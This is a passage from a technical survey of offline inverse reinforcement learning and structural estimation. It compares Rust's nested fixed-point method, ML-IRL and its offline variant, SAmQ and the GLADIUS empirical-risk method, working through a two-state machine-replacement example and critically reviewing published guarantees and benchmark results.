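The researchers compute such intervals for real data, using 731 illness episodes of employed American men from a 1987 survey. Each day a man chooses whether to work and whether to see a doctor, a setting that Donna Gilleskie modelled in 1998. The anchor action is working without seeing a doctor, and its payoff is set to zero. At the start of an illness, the estimated payoff of staying at home without seeing a doctor is 0.86 (interval 0.35 to 1.37) if the discount factor β is 0.99, and −0.41 (interval −0.57 to −0.24) if β is 0. Both intervals exclude zero, but on opposite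 sides, because each is computed with β held fixed.

They also take the anchor as given, and this anchor is hard to defend. It sets the payoff from working while ill without a visit to zero, and the model also gives recovered men a payoff of zero forever, so a day at work with influenza is worth as much as a day in good health. An ill man's soft value is then the expected discounted sum of −log π(work without a visit) until he recovers. This sum is positive, so recovery lowers his value in the model.

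The same data yield an interval that does not require an anchor. With β = 0.95, if men could not see a doctor during the first three days of an illness, the expected discounted number of visits would fall by 0.225 (interval 0.197 to 0.253). The estimated value under log π would rise by 0.379, but this does not mean that the men would be better off, because this value leaves out the shocks, and a man who sees a doctor often does so because that day's shock favours it. When the shocks are included, losing an option can only lower the value of an agent who chooses optimally.

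## Maximum-likelihood offline IRL as structural estimation

Deep PQR and GenPQR estimate choice probabilities and calculate a reward from them. Maximum-likelihood methods instead start with a reward function r_θ(s,a) with parameters θ. The analyst works out how an agent with that reward would choose, and changes θ until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones. Economists call this structural estimation because θ describes the agent's preferences, which should stay the same when its circumstances change.

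### Rust's nested fixed point

Rust estimated the bus engine model with two nested loops. The outer loop tries values of θ until the log-likelihood of the recorded choices stops improving. For each θ, the inner loop solves the decision problem by applying the soft Bellman equation repeatedly until the Q-function reaches its fixed point. The softmax rule then gives the choice probabilities π_θ, and the log-likelihood is the sum of log π_θ(a|s) over the recorded choices.

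The table shows three guesses for the Good-or-Worn machine, with β = 0.9 and the payoff of replacement fixed at zero. The owner replaces 20 per cent of Good machines and 50 per cent of Worn ones.

| Reward for keeping (Good, Worn) | Predicted replacement (Good, Worn) | Log-likelihood per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50%, 50% | −0.693 |
| 1.386, 0 | 28%, 70% | −0.632 |
| 1.799, 0.825 | 20%, 50% | −0.586 |

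The middle guess is the log odds of keeping, which would be right for a myopic owner. A forward-looking owner with those rewards would replace too many Worn machines, because a Good machine next period also has value.

The inner loop takes a lot of computation. Each pass multiplies the error by up to β, so shrinking the error a thousandfold can take 66 passes with β = 0.9 and about 69,000 with Rust's 0.9999. Rust used Newton's method to shorten the loop, and his model had only 90 mileage levels.

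Maximum-entropy IRL has the same two loops. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) proves that maximum-entropy IRL has the same objective and gradient as Rust's method when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The paper also compares the nested approach with two shortcuts. Hotz and Miller's method computes the value of the agent's estimated policy instead of solving for the best one. Nested pseudo-likelihood (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2002) repeats that calculation with the policy fitted in the previous round, and it converges to Rust's solution if the first estimate is close enough.

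On a simulated grid of 64 by 64 cells, the nested method took 10,699 seconds to train, pseudo-likelihood took 341 and Hotz–Miller took 104. With plenty of data, all three recovered similar rewards. With few trajectories, the nested method did better when three features (path, obstacle and goal) described every cell. It needs only the expert's average features, which can be estimated from few trajectories, while the other two methods need the expert's choice probabilities throughout the state space. The advantage disappeared when every state had its own feature, and also in a test with a neural-network reward.

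### The gradient of the likelihood

Trying values of θ at random is hopeless for a neural network with thousands of parameters, so the outer loop needs a gradient. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, derive one for the discounted log-likelihood

L(θ) = E_expert[Σ_t βᵗ log π_θ(a_t|s_t)].

The weights βᵗ make early choices count more than late ones. Rust's likelihood has no such weights, but they simplify the algebra. By the softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation,

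log π_θ(a|s) = r_θ(s,a) + β E[V_θ(s') | s,a] − V_θ(s).

In the discounted sum, the expected value of the next state at each step cancels against the value subtracted one step later. Only the rewards and the value of the starting state remain:

L(θ) = E_expert[Σ_t βᵗ r_θ(s_t,a_t)] − E[V_θ(s₀)].

To differentiate the last term, note that the derivative of log Σ exp Q is the average derivative of Q under the softmax probabilities. The derivative of Q is in turn the derivative of the current reward plus β times the expected derivative of V at the next state. Substituting one into the other repeatedly follows the model's own policy forward in time, so that

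∇L(θ) = E_expert[Σ_t βᵗ ∇r_θ(s_t,a_t)] − E_model[Σ_t βᵗ ∇r_θ(s_t,a_t)].

The gradient raises the reward of what the expert does more often than the model and lowers the reward of what the model does more often. If every action in every state has its own parameter, the gradient is a difference between discounted counts. For a machine that starts Good, with every reward initially at zero, the counts are:

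| | Owner | Model | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, Good | 4.84 | 3.55 | 1.29 |
| Replace, Good | 1.21 | 3.55 | −2.34 |
| Keep, Worn | 1.98 | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| Replace, Worn | 1.98 | 1.45 | 0.53 |

Both rewards for a Worn machine rise by the same amount, although the model already predicts the owner's choices for Worn machines correctly. They rise because the owner keeps Good machines longer than the model predicts, and so ends up with a Worn one more often than predicted.

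### One policy step for each reward step

Solving the inner problem completely before each change in θ is wasteful, because the change makes the solution out of date. Siliang Zeng, Chenliang Li, Alfredo Garcia and Mingyi Hong removed the inner loop in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022). Their algorithm, ML-IRL, repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the soft Q-function of the current policy under the current reward.
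2. Make the softmax of those Q-values the new policy.
3. Pick one recorded trajectory and simulate another with the new policy.
4. Compute the discounted sum of reward gradients along each trajectory, and move θ by a small step in the direction of the difference.

The policy stays close to optimal for the current reward, though it is never exactly optimal. Under a fixed reward, repeated policy steps shrink the error geometrically, and small steps in θ keep the reward from changing faster than the policy can adjust.

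The journal version of this work, by Zeng, Hong and Garcia, gives a finite-time guarantee. With K rounds and a reward step size proportional to 1/√K, the gap between the policy's log probabilities and the optimal ones, averaged over the rounds, is at most of order 1/√K plus a multiple of ε, the largest error in the estimated Q-values. The same bound holds for the squared length of the gradient. Reducing the 1/√K term tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds, and more rounds do not reduce the ε term.

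The guarantee is weaker for large problems than the article's title suggests. One of its constants grows with the square root of the number of states times the number of actions, so the bound is infinite if the state is continuous. The researchers acknowledge this and rely on experiments to show that the algorithm still works on large problems. They also assume that the analyst knows the transition probabilities or can simulate them.

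Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, object that nobody can ensure a small ε in practice. They point out that the theorem does not cover the 2022 implementation, because it takes several steps of soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, for each policy update.

### Stationary points and global maxima

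The 2022 guarantee concerns stationary points, where the gradient is zero. With a nonlinear reward, a stationary point can fit the choices poorly. Suppose the analyst writes the rewards for keeping a Good and a Worn machine as θ₁² and θ₂², with the reward for replacement set to zero, and starts the algorithm at θ₁ = θ₂ = 0. The derivative of θ² is 2θ, so the gradient is zero and the algorithm stays at its starting point. The resulting model predicts that the owner replaces half of all Good machines, although θ₁ = 1.341 and θ₂ = 0.908 would fit the choices perfectly.

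A reward that is linear in θ avoids this problem. For any fixed policy, the expected discounted reward plus entropy is then a linear function of θ. V_θ(s₀) is the maximum of these linear functions over all policies, so it is convex. L(θ) is a linear function minus a convex one, so it is concave and every stationary point is a global maximum. Zeng, Hong and Garcia prove the same result by showing that the likelihood problem is the dual of maximum-entropy IRL. They also report that Rust's likelihood, which omits the discount weights, is not concave for one of his groups of buses, so the weights matter.

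A concave function can have many maxima, so Zeng, Hong and Garcia add a condition to get a unique solution. They assume that the analyst knows the true reward of a reference action, the anchor action, in the states. This assumption appears only in the corollaries about uniqueness and convergence to the true maximizer, and the algorithm does not hold the reference action's reward at its known value. Without the condition, they say, the policy still converges to the expert's, but the parameters need not converge.

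Zhang and colleagues extend the global result to very wide neural networks with one hidden layer. The wider the network, the less training changes each weight and the closer the reward is to linear in the weights, so the concavity argument holds approximately. Their version updates the Q-network once per reward step. Its error shrinks like K^(−1/8) in the number of rounds K, so halving the error takes 256 times as many rounds. They too assume in their final corollary that one action's reward is known.

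For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.9, Zeng, Hong and Garcia's formula requires about 74,000 expert trajectories to bring the log-likelihood within 0.1 of its maximum with 95 per cent confidence. Zhang and colleagues' corollary divides the corresponding number by the square of the network's width, so a network with 300 hidden units would need less than one trajectory. This can be right only if the rewards shrink as the network widens. Both proofs also apply a bound for a fixed reward to a reward estimated from the same data, which requires a bound that holds for all candidate rewards at once.

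### What selects one reward from the family

The log-likelihood depends on θ only through the choice probabilities, so it is the same for rewards that differ only by shaping. Something other than the likelihood must determine which of these rewards the algorithm reports.

If the reward is linear in its parameters, gradient ascent with exact gradients and unlimited demonstrations ends at the best-fitting reward closest to its starting point. This is because shaping adds only Φ(s₀) over a whole trajectory, which changes the expert's and the model's average returns by the same amount, so the gradient has no component in any shaping direction.

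For the machine, with a separate parameter for each of the four rewards and all of them starting at zero, the closest best-fitting reward is:

- Keep, Good: 0.505
- Replace, Good: −0.825
- Keep, Worn: 0.104
- Replace, Worn: 0.217

These rewards reproduce the owner's choices exactly, yet they make a Worn machine worth 0.13 more than a Good one. When the reward for replacement was fixed at zero, a Good machine was worth 0.92 more. The new normalization comes from starting the rewards at zero and measuring distance by the sum of squared differences, not from anyone's deliberate choice.

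Regularization can make the same selection. A very small penalty on squared rewards leads to these four numbers from any starting point. The optimizer also matters because methods such as Adam, which Zhang and colleagues use, rescale each parameter's step and can end at a different reward. In a neural network, distance depends on the weights and on how they are shared between states, so changing the architecture can also change the selected reward.

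Parameterization selects a reward more strongly because it can exclude most of the shaping family. Rust's linear cost function and the state-only reward that Zeng, Hong and Garcia use in some experiments both do this. The selected reward is then correct only if the restriction is correct. An analyst who trusts an anchor more than the reward the network tends to select can apply the anchor value equation to the fitted choice probabilities, or build the anchor into the estimation, as the next section describes.

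Zeng, Hong and Garcia maximize a surrogate instead of the ordinary log-likelihood of the recorded choices. The surrogate is the average discounted reward along the recorded trajectories minus the expected V_θ(s₀). They argue that it is closer to L(θ) than the ordinary log-likelihood is, because it leaves out chance variation in the recorded next states. But in a finite sample, shaping cancels only if that variation is included. If the recorded machines happened to wear out more often than their true probability implies, making Worn machines more valuable can raise the surrogate without changing any predicted choice.

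### Learning the transitions from a fixed record

With offline data, the analyst cannot simulate the model's path in the real environment. In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) instead train a transition model P̂ on a dataset of transitions, which need not come from the expert, and then run ML-IRL inside P̂. They call this method Offline ML-IRL.

A policy trained inside a learned model tends to exploit the model's mistakes. To prevent this, the agent in the inner problem maximizes r_θ(s,a) + U(s,a) plus entropy, where U(s,a) ≤ 0 is a penalty that is larger in magnitude where the model is less certain. In the experiments, several neural networks each predict the next state as a Gaussian distribution, and the penalty is based on the largest predicted spread. This spread reflects randomness in the environment as well as uncertainty due to limited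 data, so some penalty can remain even with unlimited data.

The surrogate now combines the expert's path in the real environment with a value computed in the learned one. Zeng and colleagues show that the two objectives differ by

L(θ) − L̂(θ) = β/(1−β) · E_expert[Σ_s' V_θ(s') (P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a))],

with the expectation taken over the expert's discounted visits. Only transition errors at states and actions that the expert visits contribute to this gap. The transition data therefore need to cover the expert's behaviour and not the whole environment. For finite state spaces, the number of observations in their bound grows with the number of state–action pairs the expert visits multiplied by the number of states it visits.

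Their main theorem bounds how far the estimate's log-likelihood falls below the maximum. If some reward reproduces the expert's policy inside the learned model, this shortfall equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's choice probabilities and the predicted ones, divided by 1−β. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The theorem therefore concerns how well the estimate imitates the expert's choices. It imposes no anchor and does not bound the error of the reward itself, although the researchers describe their aim as recovering the true reward.

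The machine example shows how transition error gets into the reward. Suppose the learned model puts the probability that a kept Good machine wears out at 0.4, when the true probability is 0.5. The owner's discounted number of periods with a Worn machine is 3.96, but an agent making the same choices in the learned model would have only 3.44. The gradient therefore raises the rewards for having a Worn machine, even though the difference comes from the transition error and not from the owner's preferences.

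If each state and action has its own reward, the surrogate can increase without limit. The analyst can raise the value of a Worn machine by 1 and use shaping under the learned transitions to keep every predicted choice the same. Each such change raises the surrogate by 0.435, so no reward brings the gradient to zero. A limit on the size of rewards, which Zeng and colleagues assume in their statistical analysis, would stop the increase, but the estimate would then depend on the limit. With the same error in the transition model, the reward for keeping a Good machine in the earlier anchor calculation changed only from 1.799 to 1.716.

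The penalty can also distort the reward. Choices inside the learned model depend on r + U, so a flexible reward can fit them by cancelling U. If the analyst penalizes keeping a Good machine by 0.3, fixes the reward for replacement at zero with no penalty, and fits the choices exactly, the estimated reward for keeping rises from 1.716 to 2.016. A penalty meant to make the policy cautious therefore raises the estimated reward where the model is uncertain. Anyone who later uses that reward without the same penalty will overstate how attractive the action is.

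### Returns on control benchmarks

Most of the experiments measure return, the total true reward a trained policy collects. The tasks come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which software controls walking and hopping robots. The table gives Zeng, Hong and Garcia's results with five expert trajectories, averaged over five runs. GAIL is an adversarial method that learns only a policy. IQ-Learn learns a Q-function and derives a reward from it, and f-IRL learns a state-only reward by matching the states the expert visits.

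| Task | GAIL | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | ML-IRL, state-only | ML-IRL, state–action | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,763 | 3,039 | 3,116 | 3,131 | 3,290 | 3,531 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,085 | 4,563 | 4,752 | 4,661 | 4,846 | 5,073 |
| Walker | 3,610 | 4,361 | 4,562 | 4,368 | 4,703 | 5,472 |
| Ant | 2,972 | 4,363 | 5,124 | 4,832 | 5,157 | 5,857 |
| Humanoid | 3,175 | 5,227 | 5,400 | 5,149 | 5,282 | 5,339 |

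ML-IRL with a state–action reward had the highest return on four of the five tasks, but it led f-IRL by between 0.6 and 5.6 per cent, and the table does not report the spread between runs. Behaviour cloning, which trains a classifier or regression to copy the expert's actions, scored below 1,000 on every task.

Because of shaping, high returns in the original environment are weak evidence that the learned reward is right. A harder test uses the disabled ant from Fu and colleagues' experiment. The reward ML-IRL learned from one expert trajectory of the original ant produced a return of 188 on the disabled ant, compared with 156 for f-IRL, 130 for AIRL, −1 for IQ-Learn and 320 for the true reward. ML-IRL's reward depended only on the state in this test, and that restriction served as the normalization. ML-IRL achieved a higher return, 222, when trained directly on the disabled ant with the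 original ant's demonstrations.

Neither test reports how far the estimated reward is from the true one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice Estimation with High-Dimensional State Space and Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia), the Operations Research version, comes closest, with a small grid-world experiment in its electronic companion. It reports that, with 30 demonstrations, ML-IRL recovered the reward about as accurately as nested maximum-entropy IRL and converged much faster. It supports this with pictures of the recovered rewards and gives no error figures.

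Zeng and colleagues used D4RL, a public collection of recorded robot data, for the offline method. They trained the transition model on records from a half-trained policy ("medium"), from its training history ("medium-replay") or from a mixture of half-trained and expert policies ("medium-expert"), and supplied 5,000 expert demonstrations. Each cell below gives the return of Offline ML-IRL as a percentage of the expert's, with the figure for the best competing method in brackets.

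| Transition data | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 70 (88) | 63 (37) | 74 (59) |
| Medium-replay | 87 (88) | 76 (37) | 74 (59) |
| Medium-expert | 95 (95) | 92 (37) | 78 (59) |

Offline ML-IRL clearly outperforms the other methods on Half-Cheetah and Walker but never has the highest return on Hopper. As the theory predicts, its returns are highest with the medium-expert data, which cover the expert's behaviour best. On Hopper, it loses by a small margin in two of the three tests. With medium data, it scored 20 per cent below ValueDICE, an imitation method, and also below behaviour cloning, although Zeng and colleagues say that the gap is small where their method loses.

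They also used the reward learned with medium-expert data to label the medium-replay transitions, then trained a new policy on the labelled data. Its returns were similar to those of the full method. The robots and their physics were the same in both datasets, so a heavily shaped reward could have passed this test too.

### Grouping states before maximum likelihood

Another way to make Rust's method tractable is to reduce the number of states. In 2023 Geng and colleagues proposed SAmQ, which estimates Q-values, groups states with similar Q-values, and then runs maximum likelihood as if each group were a single state. Kang and colleagues report that the grouping uses k-means clustering. Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan had independently proposed a similar method in 2022 that splits the state space recursively instead.

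With a few dozen groups in place of millions of states, the inner loop again takes little computation. Kang and colleagues note that the solution to the grouped problem is not generally optimal for the original one. The resulting error affects rewards more than choices. A state with a high payoff now and poor prospects can have the same Q-values as one with a low payoff now and good prospects, and putting them in one group gives both the same reward.

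If the algorithm clusters states by their Q-values, the normalization can affect the clusters before the likelihood is computed. Shaping adds Φ(s) to every Q-value in a state, so two states can have nearly equal Q-values under one anchor and very different ones under another. Changing the anchor can therefore change the clusters and the fitted model. Clustering on differences in Q-values between actions would remove this dependence, but it would also group states that differ only in value.

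### How later work ranks these methods

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested their single-loop version with one expert trajectory instead of five. It scored 3,263 on Hopper, 5,075 on Half-Cheetah, 5,182 on Walker and 4,920 on Ant, beating f-IRL and GAIL on all four. IQ-Learn had a higher score on Hopper, 3,546, but Zhang and colleagues marked that figure as copied from the original IQ-Learn paper. The copied IQ-Learn figure for Ant also appears in Zeng, Hong and Garcia's five-trajectory table, so the comparisons with IQ-Learn are not like for like. Zhang and colleagues did not include the 2022 algorithm separately in the comparison.

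Zhang and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units and trained the policy for ten episodes before each reward step. Their theory requires very wide networks and a single policy update, so the experiments do not test the global guarantee. They list the width requirement as a limitation of their analysis.

In Kang and colleagues' 2026 table of the methods' properties, Rust's nested method finds the global optimum but does not scale to large state spaces. Offline ML-IRL scales, but it has to estimate transitions, and its guarantee of a global optimum covers only linear rewards. SAmQ scales without a separate transition estimate but has no such guarantee. The robot benchmarks measure only return, not the burden of learning transitions with many state variables.

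They also describe Offline ML-IRL as a conservative version of Hotz and Miller's method. In Sanghvi and colleagues' classification, it would be closer to Rust's method because it never estimates the expert's choice probabilities. Instead, it repeatedly adjusts a policy towards the optimal policy for the current reward.

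## Adding the anchor to the likelihood: the empirical risk method

With maximum likelihood, the reward's normalization depends on the starting point, the optimizer or the shape of the network. Kang and colleagues instead put the anchor into the objective. Their method, presented in 2025 and revised in June 2026, trains a neural Q-function on two losses at once, without estimating the transition probabilities. They call it empirical risk minimization, the statistical term for minimizing an average loss over a sample.

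### Two losses for one Q-function

For any Q-function, let π_Q be its softmax and V_Q(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s,b) its soft value. For a record in which the agent took action a in state s, the loss is

−log π_Q(a|s) + 1[a = a₀] · { g(s) + β E[V_Q(s') | s,a₀] − Q(s,a₀) }²,

where 1[a = a₀] equals one if the agent took the anchor and zero otherwise.

The first part of the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the choice. It fixes only the differences between Q-values within a state, because shaping leaves the likelihood unchanged. The second part is the squared Bellman error at the anchor, which fixes the level of the Q-values. Once the differences are right, setting this Bellman error to zero in every state gives the anchor value equation, which has exactly one solution. The loss contains no Bellman error for the other actions because their rewards are unknown. Their estimated rewards are the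 ones that make their Bellman equations hold.

In the Good-or-Worn machine, with β = 0.9 and replacement as a zero anchor, Q-values of 1.386 for keeping a Good machine and zero for everything else reproduce the owner's choices exactly, so the first loss is at its minimum of 0.586 per choice. But V_Q(Good) is 1.609, and since replacing leads to a Good machine, the Bellman error at the anchor is 0.9 × 1.609 = 1.448 in both states. Raising all four Q-values by 1 lowers this error by only 0.1, so they must rise by 14.485 to bring it to zero, which gives the true Q-function.

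The loss therefore depends only weakly on the level of the Q-values. Near the solution, adding e to every Q-value raises the loss by (1−β)²e² per anchor record, or 0.01 for e = 1 in this example.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the true Q-function minimizes both parts, so their relative weight does not matter. In a finite sample the two can conflict, and the weight then affects the estimate.

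Dropping the Bellman part of the loss leaves behaviour cloning, and Kang and colleagues conclude that imitation is the easier problem. They report that cloning consistently did better on three standard control tasks, but their figures are closer to a tie. On Lunar Lander with 15 expert trajectories, cloning reached 107.4 per cent of the expert's score and the two-part loss reached 106.1 per cent. With one trajectory, cloning reached 103.4 per cent and the two-part loss 107.3 per cent. Both differences are small compared with the spread between episodes, and on CartPole both methods matched the expert exactly.

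### Why one next state per record biases the squared error

The Bellman error contains an expected value over next states, but each record shows only one next state. The obvious substitute is the temporal-difference error,

g(s) + β V_Q(s') − Q(s,a₀).

Its average over next states is the Bellman error. As Kang explains in his lecture note, squaring breaks this equality:

average squared temporal-difference error = (Bellman error)² + β² Var[V_Q(s') | s,a₀].

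The variance term does not shrink as the record grows. If an analyst could draw two independent next states from the same state and action, multiplying the two resulting errors would give an unbiased estimate of the squared expected error. This is why researchers call it the double-sampling problem.

Suppose the analyst knows the payoffs of keeping the machine, 1.799 if it is Good and 0.825 if it is Worn, and uses keeping as the anchor. After the owner keeps a Good machine, the next state is worth 16.094 or 15.178 with equal probability, so the variance of its value is (0.916/2)² = 0.210. Multiplying by β² = 0.81 gives 0.170, so even the true Q-function has an average squared error of 0.170 for keeping a Good machine, instead of zero.

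The analyst can reduce that figure by bringing the values of Good and Worn machines closer together. If the choice probabilities stay exactly right and the records appear in their long-run proportions, the squared temporal-difference error is smallest when the gap in value is 0.30, not 0.92. With a gap of 0.30, the implied payoffs of replacement are 0.16 for a Good machine and 0.77 for a Worn one. Both payoffs are really zero, and a longer record would lead to the same wrong numbers.

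This problem does not arise when replacement is the anchor, because replacing always leads to a Good machine, so the next value has no variance.

### A second network for the correction

The remedy is to estimate the variance and subtract it. A second network, ζ(s,a), learns to predict V_Q(s') from the current state and action. Like the similar network in Deep PQR, it estimates the average, and its remaining squared error is the variance. The corrected loss for an anchor record is

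{ g(s) + β V_Q(s') − Q(s,a₀) }² − β² { V_Q(s') − ζ(s,a₀) }².

In the example, ζ should predict 15.636 for a Good machine that the owner keeps. Both possible next values differ from this prediction by 0.458, so the subtracted term is 0.170, which removes the bias. Kang and colleagues took the correction from earlier work on ordinary reinforcement learning, including papers by Antos and colleagues (2008) and Dai and colleagues (2018).

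Their algorithm, GLADIUS, repeats two steps on small batches of records:

1. Hold Q fixed and take one gradient step that improves ζ's predictions of V_Q(s'), using the records of all actions.
2. Hold ζ fixed and take one gradient step on Q that reduces the negative log-likelihood on all records plus the corrected squared error on the anchor records.

After the last step, the estimated reward is r̂(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − β ζ̂(s,a), where the second network supplies ζ̂(s,a), the expected next value for each action. If transitions are deterministic, V_Q(s') is the expected value, so one network is enough.

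The correction works only if ζ averages over records. When states are continuous, hardly any state-action pair occurs twice, and a very flexible ζ can reproduce the recorded V_Q(s') for each record. The subtracted term is then zero, which brings back the biased loss. The network for ζ must be flexible enough to learn the average but not so flexible that it memorizes the sample.

### The convergence guarantee

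The previous section gave an example in which gradient ascent stops at a poor fit because the slope there is zero. Kang and colleagues exclude such points with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. A loss L with minimum L* satisfies it if there is a constant c > 0 such that

½ ‖∇L‖² ≥ c (L − L*)

for all parameter values under consideration. In plain words, the slope can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. The loss need not be convex and may have many minima, but every flat point is a global minimum. Kang and colleagues prove that the empirical negative log-likelihood, the empirical Bellman error, their sum and the second network's regression all satisfy the condition.

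They combine this result with earlier theorems on alternating gradient methods. After T iterations on N records, the root-mean-square error of the Q-function, averaged over the states and actions that the agent visits, is at most of order T^(−1/4) + N^(−1/2). Halving the optimization error takes 16 times as many iterations, and halving the sampling error takes four times as many records. The exponent of 1/4 is the best case, and a step size that does not suit the problem can make it smaller.

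The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

- The network can represent the true Q-function exactly.
- At every state–action pair that enters the loss, each network can change its output independently of the other pairs, and it keeps this ability throughout training. This takes at least as many parameters as pairs. Very wide networks with smooth activation functions and random starting weights have the property with high probability.
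- The agent takes every action with positive probability in every state it can reach, as in the earlier anchor calculation.
- The excess loss limits the squared error of the Q-function, up to a constant factor.

That last constant can be very large. Adding e to every Q-value doesn't change the choices but creates a Bellman error of (1−β)e, so the constant is at least 1/[p(1−β)²], where p is the anchor's share of the records. In the bus simulations below, it is at least 900. With Rust's discount factor of 0.9999 and the same p, it would exceed 200 million. A uniform shift affects the reward much less, changing it by only (1−β)e.

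For continuous states, the assumption about network flexibility also undermines the correction. If no pair repeats, a second network that can adjust every output independently can memorize every next value. Accordingly, the empirical Bellman error in the proof becomes the ordinary squared temporal-difference error when every anchor state in the sample is distinct. The bound for new data then depends on constants, and the theorem does not show that these stay fixed as the sample and the networks grow.

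The theorem does not show that training reaches a global minimum for ordinary deep networks, which have fewer parameters than there are distinct records. It also does not bound the error of ζ, even though the reward estimate depends on ζ as much as on Q.

### The standard bus-engine experiment

Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a simulated version of Rust's problem with 20 mileage levels and β = 0.95. Keeping an engine costs 1 per unit of mileage, and replacing it costs 5. A kept engine gains one to four units of mileage with equal probability, and a new engine starts at mileage 1. Each trajectory covers 100 decisions. They trained on 80 per cent of the trajectories and measured the estimated reward's mean absolute percentage error on the rest.

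| Trajectories | Rust's method | ML-IRL | GLADIUS | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 4.92 | 114 | 81 |
| 250 | 1.37 | 1.10 | 0.84 | 3.65 | 113 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 1.55 | 113 | 72 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.12 | – | 119 | 46 |

GLADIUS has the lowest error in every row, but the methods did not start with the same information. Rust's method and ML-IRL received the true transition probabilities and the correct linear form of the reward, but had to estimate the replacement cost. GLADIUS received neither the probabilities nor the form of the reward, but evidently received the replacement payoff as its anchor. In the two runs that Kang and colleagues print in full, its estimates of that payoff all lie between −4.999 and −5.013. Replacements make up about 44 per cent of the held-out decisions, so nearly half of the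 decisions it was scored on had a payoff it was given.

Comparing the methods on the payoff of keeping the engine is a fairer test. In the reported run with 50 trajectories, GLADIUS's error on this payoff is 6.2 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent for Rust's method and 4.1 per cent for ML-IRL. In the run with 1,000 trajectories, GLADIUS has the lowest error of the three, at 0.5 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for Rust's method and 1.3 per cent for ML-IRL.

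The correct linear form also helps at mileages where the manager almost never keeps the engine. With 50 trajectories, GLADIUS estimates the payoff of keeping at mileage 10 at −13.7, while Rust's method estimates −9.7 and the true value is −10. With 1,000 trajectories, GLADIUS estimates −9.4 and Rust's method −10.1.

The known replacement cost is a better explanation for GLADIUS's advantage over the informed methods than the one Kang and colleagues give, which is the concentration of the data at low mileages. By the usual large-sample formula, giving Rust's method the replacement cost as well would cut its average error by about two thirds. The concentration of the data is unlikely to be the main reason, because the linear form is exactly right and no method that uses only the same information can beat maximum likelihood in large samples.

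Even with the anchor, GLADIUS's errors in the largest samples are surprisingly small. Its estimate of the reward for keeping an engine at mileage 1 depends mainly on how often the manager replaces engines at that mileage, which is 9.3 per cent of the time. An error of 0.1 percentage points in that frequency changes the estimated reward by about 0.022, or 2.2 per cent. With 5,000 trajectories, the training data contain about 176,000 decisions at mileage 1, which gives the estimated frequency a standard error of 0.07 percentage points.

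The typical error in the reward is then 1.2 per cent. Since 40 per cent of the held-out decisions are of this kind, they alone should add about 0.5 percentage points to the average error. The published average for all decisions is 0.12 per cent. A network can reduce noise by pooling data across mileages, but even fitting a straight line to the log odds would leave an error of about 0.4 per cent. Kang and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

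The errors of IQ-Learn and behaviour cloning have a different source. Estimating a reward of zero everywhere would give an error of exactly 100 per cent, and IQ-Learn's error was larger. Both methods lack a known payoff to determine which reward their Q-functions correspond to. Kang and colleagues instead explain that neither method enforces the Bellman equation, but every Q-function satisfies that equation for some reward. The descriptions of SAmQ, IQ-Learn and behaviour cloning do not mention an anchor. An analyst could have applied the anchor value equation to the cloned choice probabilities, which is roughly what Deep PQR does, but the experiments include neither Deep PQR nor GenPQR.

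The experiment also cannot test the bias correction. A replaced engine always returns to mileage 1, so the value after the anchor has no variance. The second network matters here only for estimating the value after the manager keeps the engine.

### Adding irrelevant variables

In the high-dimensional version, each state also contains up to 100 variables drawn at random from the integers between −10 and 10. These variables affect neither payoffs nor mileage, but the methods are not given this information. All tests use 1,000 trajectories.

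| Irrelevant variables | GLADIUS | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.24 | 1.79 | 112 | 151 |
| 5 | 2.51 | 2.77 | 192 | 171 |
| 20 | 6.07 | – | 180 | 180 |
| 50 | 9.76 | – | 282 | 205 |
| 100 | 11.35 | – | 321 | 289 |

GLADIUS's error grows more slowly than the number of possible states, which is enormous with 100 extra variables. GLADIUS's lead over SAmQ is within the reported standard errors, and Kang and colleagues give no SAmQ results beyond five variables.

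These tests are also the furthest from the theorem's conditions. The networks have two hidden layers of ten units, which gives about 1,150 parameters when there are 100 extra variables. The training data contain 80,000 decisions, nearly all in distinct states, so the networks cannot adjust their output at each state independently. GLADIUS still performs reasonably well, but the theorem's guarantee does not explain this result.

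Kang and colleagues left Rust's method and ML-IRL out of this comparison because neither can handle so many states. Some parametric methods can, including Adusumilli and Eckardt's semi-gradient method, which estimates a linear reward from observed next states, without transition probabilities. *Replications*, part of the documentation for the EconIRL software package, reports a test of this method on a related bus problem with up to 20 irrelevant variables. With data from only 150 buses over 30 periods, the estimated mileage coefficient stayed between −0.1465 and −0.1481, close to the true value of −0.15. The intercept was about 5 per cent too low, but neither error grew with the number of irrelevant variables. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but an analyst who knows that the reward is linear in mileage may not need a neural reward to handle a large state.

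### How the comparison table treats rival methods

In Kang and colleagues' table of methods, GLADIUS is the only one with every desirable property. However, the table applies its standards inconsistently. It gives ML-IRL only a partial mark for a global guarantee that covers linear rewards, but gives GLADIUS a full mark for one that covers linear models and very wide networks. It also omits Zhang and colleagues' 2025 extension of ML-IRL, which has a global guarantee for very wide networks too.

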